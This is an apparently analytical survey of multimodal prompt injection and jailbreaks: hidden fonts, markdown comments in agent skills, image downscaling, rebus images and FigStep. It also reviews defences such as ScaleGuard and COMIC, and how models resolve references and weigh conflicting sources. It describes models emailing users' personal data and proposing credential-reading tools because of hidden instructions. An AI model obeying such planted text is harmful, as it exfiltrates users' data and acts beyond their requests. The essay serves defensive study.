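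In one of two tests, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, checked whether a model would repeat a document's hidden message about a company or a political issue when a user asked it to process the document. In PDFs, this worked 70% of the time for company messages and 63% for political ones, compared with 47% and 20% in web pages. Of the six OpenAI and Anthropic models tested, GPT-4.1 was the most vulnerable, at 77% and 80%. Repeating the hidden text within a document raised the success rate from 10% for a single copy to as much as 50%.

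The second test used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the user had earlier authorised to send messages from their Gmail account. The chat contained invented personal data, and the document's hidden text asked the model to email some of it to the attacker. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 60 chats in which the model did so. A direct request just asked for the data, while a disguised one gave an innocent reason for sending it.

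| Data in the chat | Direct request | Disguised request |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 50 | 92 |
| Ages | 67 | 100 |
| Phone numbers | 43 | 90 |
| Locations | 30 | 87 |
| Social Security numbers | 0 | 20 |
| Credit card numbers | 0 | 30 |

Direct requests for the four less sensitive kinds of data worked more often after the user had asked for a genuine email. For names, the success rate rose from 50% to 75%.

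Xiong and colleagues' regression does not support their claim that the wording of the request is decisive. Neither the wording (p = 0.755) nor an earlier email (p = 0.180) had a clear effect. Only the sensitivity of the data did, with each step up the three-level scale multiplying the odds of a leak by e^(−1.331), or about 0.26. These results are hard to reconcile with the large differences in the table, and Xiong and colleagues do not explain the conflict.

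The experiments also lack a comparison with the same instructions in an ordinary font, so their success rates measure how readily these models obeyed text in a document. The font served to hide that text from people, but the team did not measure how well it did so. They ran the fonts through 60 antivirus programs, and none flagged them. A more promising check would be to convert the page to an image, read the text from that image and compare it with the stored text, since a swapped letter should show up as a mismatch.

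Markdown, a simple way of formatting text, can contain comments that disappear when software displays the document as a web page. In *When Skills Lie*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in such a comment at the end of a skill, a file that tells an agent which tools to use and how. They then asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air to format some code. The hidden instructions were to list system settings, read files containing credentials and send data to an outside address.

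Both models proposed at least one of the three tools named in the comment when the skill contained that comment, and none when given the clean skill. After the researchers added a warning to treat skills as untrusted and forbade sensitive actions, both models stopped proposing these tools and reported the suspicious text to the user.

This is evidence that the attack can work, but it doesn't show how often it does, because the paper gives a single yes or no for each model and condition. An attempt counted as a success if the output named one of the tools, whether or not the tool ran. One of the tools reads files, which a model might have good reason to do when formatting code, even without an attack.

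Workbooks have the same weakness, since a hidden column is absent from the screen but still present in the file that the assistant reads.

### Instructions without words

Some filters extract the text from an image with optical character recognition (OCR) and search the transcript for suspicious phrases. The models described so far work from patch vectors instead, so they may pick up details missing from the transcript. A filter that examines the image before the service shrinks it also cannot find words that appear only in the smaller version.

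A model may read faint text that people and filters miss. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed instructions in ordinary photographs and chose the region, letter size and colours so that people would overlook the words but GPT-4-turbo could still read them. An OCR program that reads faint letters less well than the model would also miss them, though a better program could detect them.

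If an image contains no words, OCR extracts no text for a keyword search to match. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes how the company's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, used rows of ordinary pictures that represent a phrase, like a rebus. Each picture was harmless by itself, but the model worked out the phrase and wrote the corresponding program. Other puzzles produced commands to read or delete a file.

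NVIDIA attributes the problem to newer models that process text and images together from the start, such as Meta's Llama 4. That can't be the whole explanation, because the older LLaVA models already placed image vectors and word vectors in one sequence. Recent models are probably more exposed because they are better at solving puzzles, which NVIDIA also mentions. NVIDIA reports no success rates for its demonstrations and describes no puzzle that diverted a model from another task. The demonstrations show a gap in text filters but are weaker evidence that indirect prompt injection would work this way in practice.

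A model has to produce a text command to delete a file, whatever form the instruction took. NVIDIA therefore recommends checking the model's output and asking for confirmation before sensitive actions. These checks would also catch some instructions that arrive in a reduced image or a hidden comment. They would do less against a slanted answer, which needs no command.

### Would it help to show users what the model receives?

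Showing users the input the model receives would expose several of these attacks. If Vertex AI Studio had displayed the reduced image, users could have seen the hidden sentence. A preview of the extracted text would reveal what an altered font conceals, and a preview of the raw skill file would include the comment.

The preview has to show the image after its last conversion, so it has to come from whoever performs that step. This may be difficult for a company that builds its product on someone else's model. If the company shows its own reduced image and the model's provider then shrinks it again, the user doesn't see the version the model receives. The preview also has to keep that version's exact pixels, but the browser may resize it to fit the window.

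A user who misses faint text in a photograph or noise in an optimised picture will probably miss it again, even in an exact preview of the model's input. The user can plainly see the pictures in a rebus but may not realise that they form an instruction.

Length also makes input harder to check. The analyst could check one reduced screenshot in a few seconds, but she is unlikely to read 1,000 rows of extracted cells before every question. Wang, Ma and colleagues similarly note that people review skill files quickly and in part, and suggest that software should highlight unusual instructions. Other conversions, such as changes to audio, would be even slower to check because a user would have to listen to a preview. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a Black Hat Europe talk on the attack, lists audio changes among the steps that attackers might exploit.

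Software can do part of the checking. ScaleGuard, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built, compares the full-size picture with nine reduced versions and rejects it if words consistently appear only in the smaller ones. It would not catch a rebus, which has no words at any size. On 70 attack images, ScaleGuard lowered the success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the team adapted the attack to the detector and tried it on 40 new images, the detector lowered the rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the clean images in either test, but the samples were small, with 70 clean images in the first and 40 in the second. Each check requires ten views of the picture, and the team did not report how long that takes.

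Previews also work only if someone looks at them. An agent that browses the web for an hour may load hundreds of images while its user is doing something else, and asking the user to approve each one would defeat the purpose of using an agent. A saved copy of the converted input could help an investigator afterwards, but it would not have stopped the email with the calendar data.

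## How does the model decide what "this" or "step 3" refers to, and why is that step exposed?

Even when a user has checked exactly what the model receives, the model still has to work out which region, cell or file an expression such as "this" or "step 3" refers to. This is called reference resolution. When the analyst types "Compare our growth with the table in the picture", the model has to find "our growth" in the workbook and the right table in the screenshot. If it picks the growth column on the "Benchmarks" sheet, it will compare two sets of outside figures, and her prompt will look the same as if it had picked the right column.

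### From an expression to a target

A multimodal model usually has no separate component for resolving references. For a word like "this", the attention weights may spread over several objects. The model can answer without first outputting which object the word refers to, so a filter outside the model can't check that choice. The reference is easier to trace when an assistant writes code, because a program that reads a range of data has to specify that range.

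| Expression | What settles the target | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "the highlighted part" | Colours and layout in the image | Several parts may have highlighting |
| "C7" | The sheet, column and row | Every sheet has its own C7 |
| "the growth column" | The text of the header | Two columns may have similar headers |
| "PeerGrowth" | A definition stored in the workbook | The cells may not match the name |
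| "see prices.png", in a text file | The folder and the file name | Someone may have replaced the file |

"PeerGrowth" is a named range, a label that stands for a set of cells. A spreadsheet program looks up its definition and always finds the same cells. Once it knows the sheet, it can also find C7 without guessing. When software converts the workbook to comma-separated text, the output contains no cell addresses or name definitions, so the model has to count rows and columns to find C7 and guess from the headers which cells "PeerGrowth" refers to.

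Everything in the middle column of the table is content, and the user often didn't write it. Whoever compiled the benchmarks chose the headers and may have defined the names, and whoever made the screenshot decided what to highlight. A stranger can therefore influence which item the analyst's words refer to, as well as what that item contains.

Formulas add references she never typed. If a cell in her "Model" sheet takes its growth rate from "Benchmarks", the answer to a question about her own forecast also depends on imported data. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a test based on business workflows, found that models edit individual cells with moderate success but struggle to keep linked cells consistent.

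Current models are good at resolving clear on-screen references. *PointerBench* (2026) tests how precisely models locate items in an interface. The leading systems in it were nearly perfect on spreadsheet cells, headers and relative references. Four of them, including Claude Fable 5, scored 81.0% to 98.3% on cell edges but 70.0% to 75.3% on icons elsewhere on the screen.

Finding a cell on request is easier than using the right cells throughout a calculation. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) describes errors in referring to table data as a pervasive weakness of language models. In preliminary experiments, the model made fewer such errors when it paid more attention to the whole table just before using a value. This suggests some errors come from too little attention, though the paper did not study the causes in detail.

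### When several targets fit

A model can be good at finding a named cell and still be unable to determine which of three boxes "this" refers to. *TRIAD* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous questions, uses the term "grounding ambiguity" for cases where several objects in the scene fit the question.

Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions*, collected 5,500 questions about images and marked every region that each question could refer to. Of these, 2,437 were ambiguous, with a median of three possible regions and a mean of four. Some had more than 30. In a sample of 265 ambiguous questions, the usual cause was that the image showed several objects of the same kind, such as two mirrors when the question mentions "the mirror". Vague questions such as "What is this?" accounted for most of the rest.

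The team then asked four models whether each question was ambiguous. GPT-4o did best, at 69.6% accuracy. Always answering "unambiguous" would have scored about 56%, so even the best model recognised ambiguity only moderately well. All four models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Recognising ambiguity helps little if the model still guesses. In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tested three newer open models, each with about 8 billion parameters. On 300 ambiguous questions, the models almost never asked which object the user meant unless the researchers had told them to. They usually chose one reading and answered as if it were the only one, which gives the user no sign that the model had to choose.

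### A request in two halves

Suppose an office worker photographs a whiteboard with three tasks:

1. Book the meeting room.
2. Order lunch.
3. Cancel Friday's visit.

He types, "Write the email for step 3." He wants an email that cancels Friday's visit, but neither the prompt nor the photograph contains that full request. The prompt leaves out the email's purpose, which appears in the photograph as one of three tasks, with nothing there to indicate which one he wants done.

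Suppose the company's assistant may not cancel visits without a manager's approval. A filter that checks only the prompt finds nothing about cancelling. One that checks only the photograph finds the word "Cancel", but blocking the photograph would also block "Write the email for step 2", an allowed request to order lunch. To apply the rule correctly, the filter needs the operation-target pair, meaning the requested action and the item the model applies it to. Here the operation is "write the email" and the target is "Cancel Friday's visit".

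A jailbreak can exploit the same division. Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) showed in *FigStep* that models would often answer a forbidden question if it appeared as text in a picture and the typed prompt was harmless. They wrote 500 questions with the help of GPT-4, 50 on each of ten topics, and their attack succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on average across six open models. They attribute this to safety training that covered the language model but not the vectors from the image.

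Gong and colleagues distinguish FigStep from prompt injection, in which text in the picture conflicts with the user's request. In FigStep, the prompt is a request to carry out the task in the picture, so a defence that checks for conflict between the picture and the prompt would miss it.

### How COMIC examines the pair

Oaphy, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *COMIC*, propose a gate outside the model that resolves the reference before the model answers, and either forwards the request or blocks it. They assume the attacker writes the prompt and supplies the image, so the attack is a jailbreak.

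Their design follows from three observations about existing defences. Filters that judge the prompt and image as a whole are least reliable when harm appears only after the model connects the request to one part of the image. Filtering gets harder the more the harm depends on finding that part, especially if it is small and the prompt mentions it only indirectly. Ambiguous references add risk because a filter that settles on one target too early may discard the harmful one. These observations are plausible, but Oaphy and colleagues illustrate each with an example and don't measure how quickly defences deteriorate as references become harder to resolve.

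COMIC processes a request in these steps:

1. A parser with fixed rules identifies the operation, such as summarising, translating or following, and the reference type. The types include a highlighted region, a numbered step, a diagram node and an interface element.
2. If the prompt refers to no particular part of the image, COMIC checks the prompt and any text or caption from the image, then forwards or blocks the request on that basis.
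3. Otherwise, OCR finds the regions that contain text, and an object detector proposes other candidates, such as icons. Each candidate has a position, a type, a description and a confidence score.
4. COMIC scores how well each candidate fits the reference, using its wording, position and layout. It keeps the five best.
5. It estimates how risky the requested operation would be on each of the five.
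6. It forwards the request only if the highest of these risks is below one threshold and the quality of the evidence reaches another.

For "Write the email for step 3", the parser should identify the operation as writing and the reference as a numbered step. OCR would supply the three tasks as candidates, and the third should fit best because of its number. The gate would then check whether writing an email about that task is allowed.

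Oaphy and colleagues first express the idea as a probability:

p(unsafe | P, I) = Σ p(unsafe | o, i, P, I) × p(i | o, r, P, I) × p(o, r | P)

Here P is the prompt, I is the image, *o* is the operation, *r* is the reference type and *i* is the target. The sum is a weighted average over all combinations of *o*, *r* and *i*, with more weight on targets the user is more likely to have meant.

The gate uses the maximum risk among the possible targets instead of the average. Suppose a user asks for a summary of "the highlighted part", the image has three highlighted parts, and the gate assigns them risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80. If all three are equally likely targets, the average risk is (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.80)/3, or about 0.32. With a threshold of 0.5, a rule based on the average would forward the request, but the gate blocks it because the maximum is 0.80.

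The average correctly gives the chance that this one request is harmful. But an attacker knows which part he means and benefits if two harmless parts lower the average. The maximum rule removes that advantage if the harmful part is among the five candidates.

A low risk score may also mean only that the gate couldn't read the text, which is why COMIC uses the evidence-quality threshold. The quality score depends on the confidence of the OCR and the object detector, how well the candidates cover the image, how many remain, and how far the best one is ahead of the others. If the highest risk is 0.10 but the quality score is below its threshold, COMIC still blocks the request.

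Oaphy and colleagues fixed both thresholds on separate data before the tests, but they don't give the threshold values or the formula for the quality score. They describe the risk estimate as a fixed set of rules but write it as a linear layer with weights, and they don't explain where the weights came from. These gaps make it hard to judge how the gate would behave on other material.

### The reported results

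The team tested COMIC on four older open models. The attacks were 500 samples from FigStep and 150 from JailBreakV-28K, a larger and more varied collection of jailbreaks. To check whether the models remained useful, the team ran MM-Vet, a set of harmless questions that test recognition, reading, spatial awareness and similar skills. Each table cell shows the result without a defence on the left and with COMIC on the right.

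| Model | FigStep success (%) | JailBreakV-28K success (%) | MM-Vet score | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 14.68 → 0.08 | 60.27 → 2.70 | 37.3 → 37.5 | 3.48 → 3.72 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.58 → 0.08 | 56.39 → 2.70 | 30.3 → 32.1 | 3.52 → 3.76 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 11.95 → 0.09 | 67.15 → 2.90 | 20.0 → 24.9 | 10.38 → 11.03 |
| Qwen-VL | 24.01 → 0.11 | 22.99 → 3.20 | 40.5 → 40.6 | 1.91 → 2.16 |

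Taken at face value, these are excellent results. The attacks almost stop working, the models lose none of their ability, and the delay is about a quarter of a second in most cases.

But one success in 500 attempts is 0.2%, so a single run can't produce a rate of 0.08%. Averaging over FigStep's ten topics doesn't explain it either, because one success among a topic's 50 questions is 2% for that topic and still 0.2% overall. Two successes across five runs of 500 would give 0.08%, but Oaphy and colleagues mention neither repeated runs nor weighting, so the FigStep rates for COMIC are unexplained. Two of the JailBreakV-28K rates have the same problem, because 2.90% and 3.20% of 150 attempts are 4.35 and 4.8, which aren't whole numbers.

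Even if no attack had succeeded in 500 independent attempts, the result would not justify so much precision, because the 95% upper confidence bound on the true success rate would still be about 0.6%.

Many of the figures without COMIC also appear in *Immune* (2024), an earlier paper on a defence that steers the model's choice of each token towards safe answers. The two papers give the same undefended FigStep rates to the second decimal place, the same rates for all the rival defences, and the same running times for three of the four models. Independent measurements are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the matching figures probably come from *Immune*, although Oaphy and colleagues state that they evaluated all defences under one fixed protocol.

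If so, the comparison may not be fair. *Immune* counted an attack as successful if any of three answers was harmful, and tested many combinations of text and image from JailBreakV-28K. Oaphy and colleagues used a subset of 150 and mention neither a three-answer rule nor who or what judged the answers. A gate measured on one answer per attack would look better than a rival measured on three. The running times may also come from different computers, in which case we can learn little from the quarter-second delay.

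*Immune* reports oddly low FigStep success rates for undefended models, including about 12% and 21% for its versions of MiniGPT-4 built on the language model Vicuna. Gong and colleagues reported an average of 82.5% across six models, two of which were also Vicuna versions of MiniGPT-4. Those two must have averaged at least 47.5%, even if the attack always worked on the other four. Different model versions, samples or judges could explain the gap, but it shows how much a FigStep success rate depends on how a team measures it.

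MiniGPT-4's MM-Vet score rises from 20.0 to 24.9 with COMIC, which is also puzzling. COMIC either passes a request on unchanged or blocks it, so it can't improve an answer. The increase must come from something else, perhaps a different test setup or random variation, which could also hide a loss from wrongly blocked questions.

### Do the tests involve finding a target?

Neither FigStep nor JailBreakV-28K is a good test of reference resolution. A FigStep picture contains little besides the text of the forbidden request, so the model has hardly anything else to choose as the referent. *Immune* describes the JailBreakV-28K attacks it used as text-based, with pictures that may be blank, random noise, natural photographs or generated images. These attacks rely mainly on the typed prompt, and COMIC may block many of them through its fallback check without resolving a reference.

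The hard cases are small phrases in busy screenshots with several plausible targets. They motivate the whole design but appear only as illustrations. The team also removed samples whose text was central to the attack but unreadable. This is reasonable for a clean experiment, but it excludes some of the cases where OCR is most likely to fail.

Oaphy and colleagues don't report what happens if the gate uses the average instead of the maximum, keeps a different number of candidates, or searches all the text in the picture for forbidden content. A plain text search might do nearly as well on FigStep. Without that comparison, the results support using a strict gate before the model, but they don't establish that the gate works because of the operation-target pair.

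### What the caution costs

COMIC can assess only the regions it finds. If OCR misses small, stylised or faint text, the later steps can't recover it, as Oaphy and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence-quality threshold helps if the gate detects that its reading is poor, but less so if OCR misses one faint line entirely and reads the rest of the image with high confidence.

Keeping five candidates would be enough for at least half of the ambiguous questions Chen and colleagues collected, since the median question had three possible regions. If a question had 30, the harmful region could rank sixth and never receive a risk score. The small differences between so many similar candidates should lower the evidence quality and make the gate block the request anyway. That would stop the attack, but also many harmless questions about crowded images.

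The maximum rule also makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the gate wrongly rates a harmless region as dangerous 5% of the time, independently for each region. It then blocks 5% of harmless requests when there is one candidate and about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) when there are five. The errors in a real image would probably be correlated, which would make the increase smaller, but keeping more candidates never lowers the maximum.

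Some of this caution seems unnecessary. If all five candidates are clearly harmless and the real target is among them, it doesn't matter for safety which one the user means. Yet the narrow gap between them lowers the evidence quality and could lead to a refusal. For example, a person who asks about "the highlighted part" of a page with three highlighted recipes might get no answer. Oaphy and colleagues accept that harmless requests may be blocked when the evidence is weak, but they don't report how often this happens with ambiguous images.

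Asking the user would often be better than refusing. Chen and colleagues suggest an interface that shows all the plausible regions and lets the user click on the right one. This would give the model a definite target and give the user a chance to notice a region she never intended. It would not stop a jailbreak, because the attacker would choose the harmful region. A safety check on the chosen pair would still be needed.

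The difficulty is to make a model ask only when it should. Riedler and colleagues tried to do this by changing the model's internal vectors while it writes, a method called activation steering. For each training question, they compared the vectors for an answer that acknowledges the ambiguity, h⁺, with those for an answer that picks one reading, h⁻. The average difference over N questions gives a direction v, which they then added to the model's current vector h:

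v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻), and h′ = h + αv

A positive α steers the model toward acknowledging ambiguity, and a negative α steers it away. Steering had little effect by itself. Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on 3% of the ambiguous questions with only steering, 44% with only a prompt telling it to ask when the target was unclear, and 92% with both.

With both, however, the models also reacted this way to clear questions. The team therefore trained a classifier to predict whether a question was ambiguous and set the sign of α accordingly. This raised the share of questions handled appropriately from 59.0% to 77.0%, averaged over the three models. Half of the test questions were ambiguous, so a model that always asked, or never did, would have scored 50%. Even with the classifier, the models mishandled nearly a quarter of the questions, and the method requires access to their internals.

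### When the gate and the model disagree

COMIC resolves the reference with its own rules, and the protected model then resolves it again separately. COMIC might resolve "the boxed text" to a harmless caption while the model resolves it to a different box. The check would then cover different content from what the model acts on, as can happen when a filter checks an image before the service shrinks it.

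Keeping five candidates reduces this risk, because the model's choice only has to be one of them. A stricter design would give the model the approved target along with the operation, so it wouldn't have to choose again. But the model would lose the surrounding content, which it may need for a good answer. For the analyst, a table without its title and notes would be less useful, though also less likely to mislead her assistant.

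COMIC would also have to work differently for her workbook. Oaphy and colleagues did not test it on spreadsheets, and its candidates come from images. A workbook is easier in some respects, because software can resolve an address or a named range exactly and list the cells before the model reads them. Column headers are harder, because "Growth" could match one column on each sheet, and those columns may hold different values. A request such as "explain the unusual rows" may also match hundreds of cells, with no reason to keep only five.

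Her main risk is also different, since it comes from indirect prompt injection. If a stranger has added an instruction to the table, the model may perform a second operation she never requested. A gate that judges only "compare" and "table" could let that operation through, because neither breaks a content rule. COMIC might flag some planted instructions, but its tests involved users who wanted harmful answers, so they don't show how well it protects a user who is the victim.

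### Files named in other files

A reference can also come from a file instead of the user. Many software projects contain a text file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how to work on the project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues) describes this as a widespread practice that agent developers strongly encourage. The text may name other files, and an agent that opens them adds their contents to the same sequence as the user's request.

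File names are usually less ambiguous than "this" because the computer finds one file at a given location. They are still exposed because the user may never have seen the reference and may not know that the file it points to exists. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) reports a demonstration, published in July, in which a text file directed a coding agent to an image that the automatic reviewers had not examined.

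A reviewer who reads only the text file can see that it refers to an image, but not what instructions the image contains. To check the full request, the reviewer has to open every file the agent could reach through such references, whatever its format. COMIC examines one prompt and one image at a time, so it would need a way to follow references between files before it could assess the resulting operation-target pair.

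## Which source does the model follow when the image, the table and the text disagree?

Suppose the assistant finds the right spreadsheet cell and the right table in the analyst's screenshot, but the two disagree. The cell on the "Benchmarks" sheet gives industry growth of 4%, and the screenshot gives 14%. The assistant reports 14% and doesn't mention the cell. The analyst can't tell from the answer that the sources conflicted or that the assistant chose between them.

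### False data and planted instructions

The figures may conflict for an innocent reason, such as a typing error or data from a different year. But a stranger could also have written 14% to make her firm's growth look weak. This attack needs no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands finds only an ordinary number. The assistant still performs the operation she requested on the target she meant.

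A planted instruction changes what the model does, while false data changes what it treats as true. Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions doesn't stop a false figure, just as it doesn't stop a slanted answer. The figure can't by itself make the model send an email, but it does harm when someone relies on the answer. Some text falls between the two, such as a note beside the table that the 4% is out of date, which is a claim about the data but may also determine which source the model uses.

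The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes jailbreaks from attacks that aim to produce misleading outputs. It treats hallucination, meaning confident but unsupported claims, as mainly a reliability problem because hallucination involves no attacker. The analyst's wrong answer could result from an attack or a reliability problem, depending on who put the 14% there and why.

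### The same passage in two carriers

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested whether the carrier alone can change an answer. They gave models the same passage as text or as a picture of that text, so the wording stayed constant. The method had four steps:

1. They asked a model a multiple-choice question five times without any evidence, and kept the question only if it gave the same answer every time. They took this to be what the model had learned in training.
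2. They chose a passage that supported a different answer.
3. They gave the model the passage and the question, once with the passage as text and once as an image.
4. They asked three times in each form, and counted the model as following the passage only if all three answers matched it.

The 13 models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and ten open ones. The passages came from two collections, ConflictQA and NQ-Swap. In ConflictQA, a language model wrote a new passage supporting the contrary answer, while NQ-Swap replaces the answer in a real passage and changes almost nothing else.

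Lee and colleagues report the difference as a normalised gap:

G = 100 × (F_image − F_text)/(F_image + F_text)

F is the percentage of questions on which the model followed the passage in that form. For Claude on ConflictQA, G was 42.86 and the difference between the image and text rates was 32 percentage points. The two rates must therefore add up to 32/0.4286, or about 75, which makes them 53% for the image and 21% for the text. The table gives rates calculated this way for five models. Its last two columns come from another test, in which the team gave the model two passages with different false answers, one as text and one as an image, and reversed their order.

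| Model | Followed the text, ConflictQA (%) | Followed the image, ConflictQA (%) | Changed source with the order, ConflictQA (%) | Changed source with the order, NQ-Swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 53 | 4 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 41 | 16 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 65 | 19 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82 | 89 | 60 | 29 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 89 | 80 | 1 | 1 |

With a single passage, nine of the 13 models followed the image more often than the text on each collection, though usually by a small margin. The models had learned different things, so each had its own set of questions, which makes comparisons between rows rough.

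The order of the sources often mattered more than the carrier. On ConflictQA, seven of the ten open models favoured whichever source came second. Across all the models, reversing the order changed which source the model followed in up to 67% of cases on ConflictQA and up to 34% on NQ-Swap. The two-passage test is closer to the analyst's situation, since a model is unlikely to have learned her benchmarks in training. However, the assistant's software, not the analyst, decides whether the cells or the screenshot come first.

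A few of the published figures can't be right. For GPT-4o with the image first on ConflictQA, the paper gives a normalised gap of 4.40 and a difference of 15 points, which would make the two rates add up to 341%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the image first on NQ-Swap, the normalised gap and the difference have opposite signs. The overall pattern doesn't depend on these figures.

How the image looks and what surrounds it also matter. Colouring the whole passage had little effect, but highlighting only the answer had a much larger one. In another test with ten passages, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered better when the one useful passage, in the middle of the list, was an image and the other nine were text. A lone image may stand out, and one screenshot among hundreds of cells might do the same.

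Telling the model to consider both the image and the text did not reliably reduce its preference for one over the other. When the image came first, the instruction reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gap in favour of the text from 69 to 18, but GPT-5.4, which had been nearly balanced with a gap of 2, then favoured the image by 71. Training Qwen on examples where the image and text conflict reduced its gap from 74 to 52 when the image came second, but only from 69 to 67 when the image came first.

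### Moving a forbidden request into the image

Lee and colleagues also tested whether delivering a request as text or in an image affects refusals. This case study is about jailbreaks and involves no disagreement between sources. It uses MM-SafetyBench, a collection of jailbreak requests in 13 categories, to compare a new condition, which puts the whole instruction into the image, with four baselines. In one baseline, the request is typed text alone. In the other three, it comes with an image: a picture generated from the key phrase, the key phrase printed on a white background, or both together.

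The table shows the attack success rate for each baseline and after the change, averaged over the 13 categories.

| Model | Typed text (%) | Generated picture (%) | Printed phrase (%) | Both (%) | Mean rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50 → 59 | 92 → 94 | 67 → 70 | 74 → 75 | 3.74 |
| InternVL3-38B | 37 → 49 | 78 → 84 | 56 → 63 | 62 → 68 | 7.93 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 58 → 72 | 91 → 97 | 78 → 84 | 78 → 89 | 9.30 |

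The attack success rate rose most compared with typed text, by 11.60 points on average, and least compared with the generated picture, by 4.97. Attacks with a generated picture already succeeded most of the time, so their rate had little room to rise. Typed text has no image, so that comparison also includes the effect of adding one.

LLaVA's average rate rose the most even though it started highest, at 76%, compared with 71% for Qwen and 58% for InternVL, so room to grow doesn't explain the difference between the models. A general preference for images doesn't explain it either, because LLaVA was the only one of the three that followed single passages more often as text than as images. Lee and colleagues offer no explanation. The models' safety training may have covered requests in images to different degrees, which would fit Gong and colleagues' account of FigStep. Whatever the cause, LLaVA's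 results suggest that a test of which facts a model accepts is a poor guide to which instructions it follows.

The rates behind these averages also vary widely by kind of request. When the team moved typed requests about illegal activity into an image, InternVL's rate stayed at 0% and Qwen's rose from 0% to 1%. InternVL's rate rose most for requests about government decisions, from 50% to 93%, and legal opinions, from 50% to 79%. Answers to those requests are less obviously harmful.

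### Charts, reports and the strength of the evidence

Earlier studies mostly found that models follow the text when sources disagree. *Words or Vision* (2025) popularized the phrase "blind faith in text", and *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) found a preference for text in most models, except Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.

In *Which Source Wins?*, a study with charts and tables, Ghosh, Gupta and Wang (2026) found that the source a model prefers depends on the task. They paired 229 charts with written reports that gave a different answer to the same question. In one pair, the chart puts California's 2019 poverty rate at 11.8% and the report puts it at 14.8%. They also paired pictures of arithmetic problems with different problems in text. They then made either the image or the text harder to read and measured how far each model moved toward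 the unaltered source.

On the arithmetic problems, five of six small open models reacted more strongly to damaged text. On the charts, all six reacted more strongly to a damaged chart, and the result held when a picture of a plain table replaced the chart. Two newer closed models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, showed the same pattern on charts. Even when the chart was slightly blurred, only 3.5% of GPT-5.6-Luna's answers that matched one of the sources gave the report's number, compared with 14.4% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's. But on clean arithmetic problems, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the text 60% to 66% of the time.

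These results suggest that the analyst's assistant could well choose the screenshot, but they don't show whether it would mention the cell. Ghosh and colleagues told the models that the sources conflicted and required a single answer, while Lee and colleagues asked for one to five words. Neither format lets a model report both figures, so these studies don't measure how often an assistant would choose one without mentioning the other.

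Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, try to explain why studies disagree. They separate how strong each source's evidence is from how heavily the model weighs it:

s = β_T e_T + β_V e_V + π

Here s is the logarithm of the odds that the model gives the text's answer over the image's, and π is the same quantity when the model sees neither source. The researchers measured e_T and e_V by showing the model each source alone and recording how far it moved the odds. They then fitted the weights β_T and β_V for each model and dataset.

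Suppose the assistant receives the cell as text and has no prior leaning, so π is 0. The cell contributes e_T = 3 with a weight of 0.65, and the screenshot contributes e_V = −2.5 with a weight of 1. Then s = 1.95 − 2.5 = −0.55, and the chance that the assistant answers "4%" is 1/(1 + e^0.55), or 37%. If the screenshot is blurred and contributes only −1, s becomes 0.95 and the chance rises to 72%. These numbers are invented, but the ratio of the weights is close to the one measured for Qwen3.5-4B on documents.

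In tests on four small open models, the formula accounted for 69% to 86% of the variation in preference under combinations of damage that the researchers had not used to fit the weights. The text's evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image's, because the passages stated the answer outright while the models had to interpret the pictures. Two of the models gave the image more weight but could still follow the text. Apparent blind faith in text may therefore be mostly a response to stronger evidence. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) similarly explains a model's choice by its relative uncertainty about each source and its stable leaning toward one of them.

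This account fits the reversal between arithmetic and charts better than it fits the results on order. Lee and colleagues call the preference between competing carriers essentially arbitrary. Barua and colleagues can largely predict it, but their formula has no term for order, and swapping the order of two sources doesn't change the evidence each provides alone. The weights would have to depend on position to explain the order results.

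### Could the models simply have misread the image?

Misreading surely explains some of these results. In tests by Barua and colleagues, slightly blurring images of documents, where small details matter, was enough to switch Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's. But misreading an image should make a model follow it less often, and Claude followed the image more than twice as often as the text. Misreading doesn't explain the effect of order either, because the image is equally legible in both positions.

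Lee and colleagues asked three open models to transcribe the images, and the transcripts scored 98 to 100 out of 100 for overlap with the original. The models could therefore read most of the text, but a model that turned 14 into 4 in a 100-word passage would still score about 99. The paper gives no such scores for Claude or the GPT models. When the team cut Qwen's images into the smaller pieces that LLaVA uses, Qwen went from favouring the image by 10 on NQ-Swap to favouring the text by 37. Some of that shift may have occurred because the altered images were harder to read, since the transcription scores don't cover them.

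van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, used a stricter check. They analysed only questions for which the model had transcribed every letter and digit correctly, and compared its answers when the question came as text, as an image or as a mixture. The best of 15 models, GPT-5-mini, gave the same answer in all three forms 90.7% of the time, and the worst did so 6.6% of the time. Almost all the models solved more questions as text. This doesn't contradict the image preference that Lee and colleagues found, because a model can reason better from text and still be readier to believe a picture.

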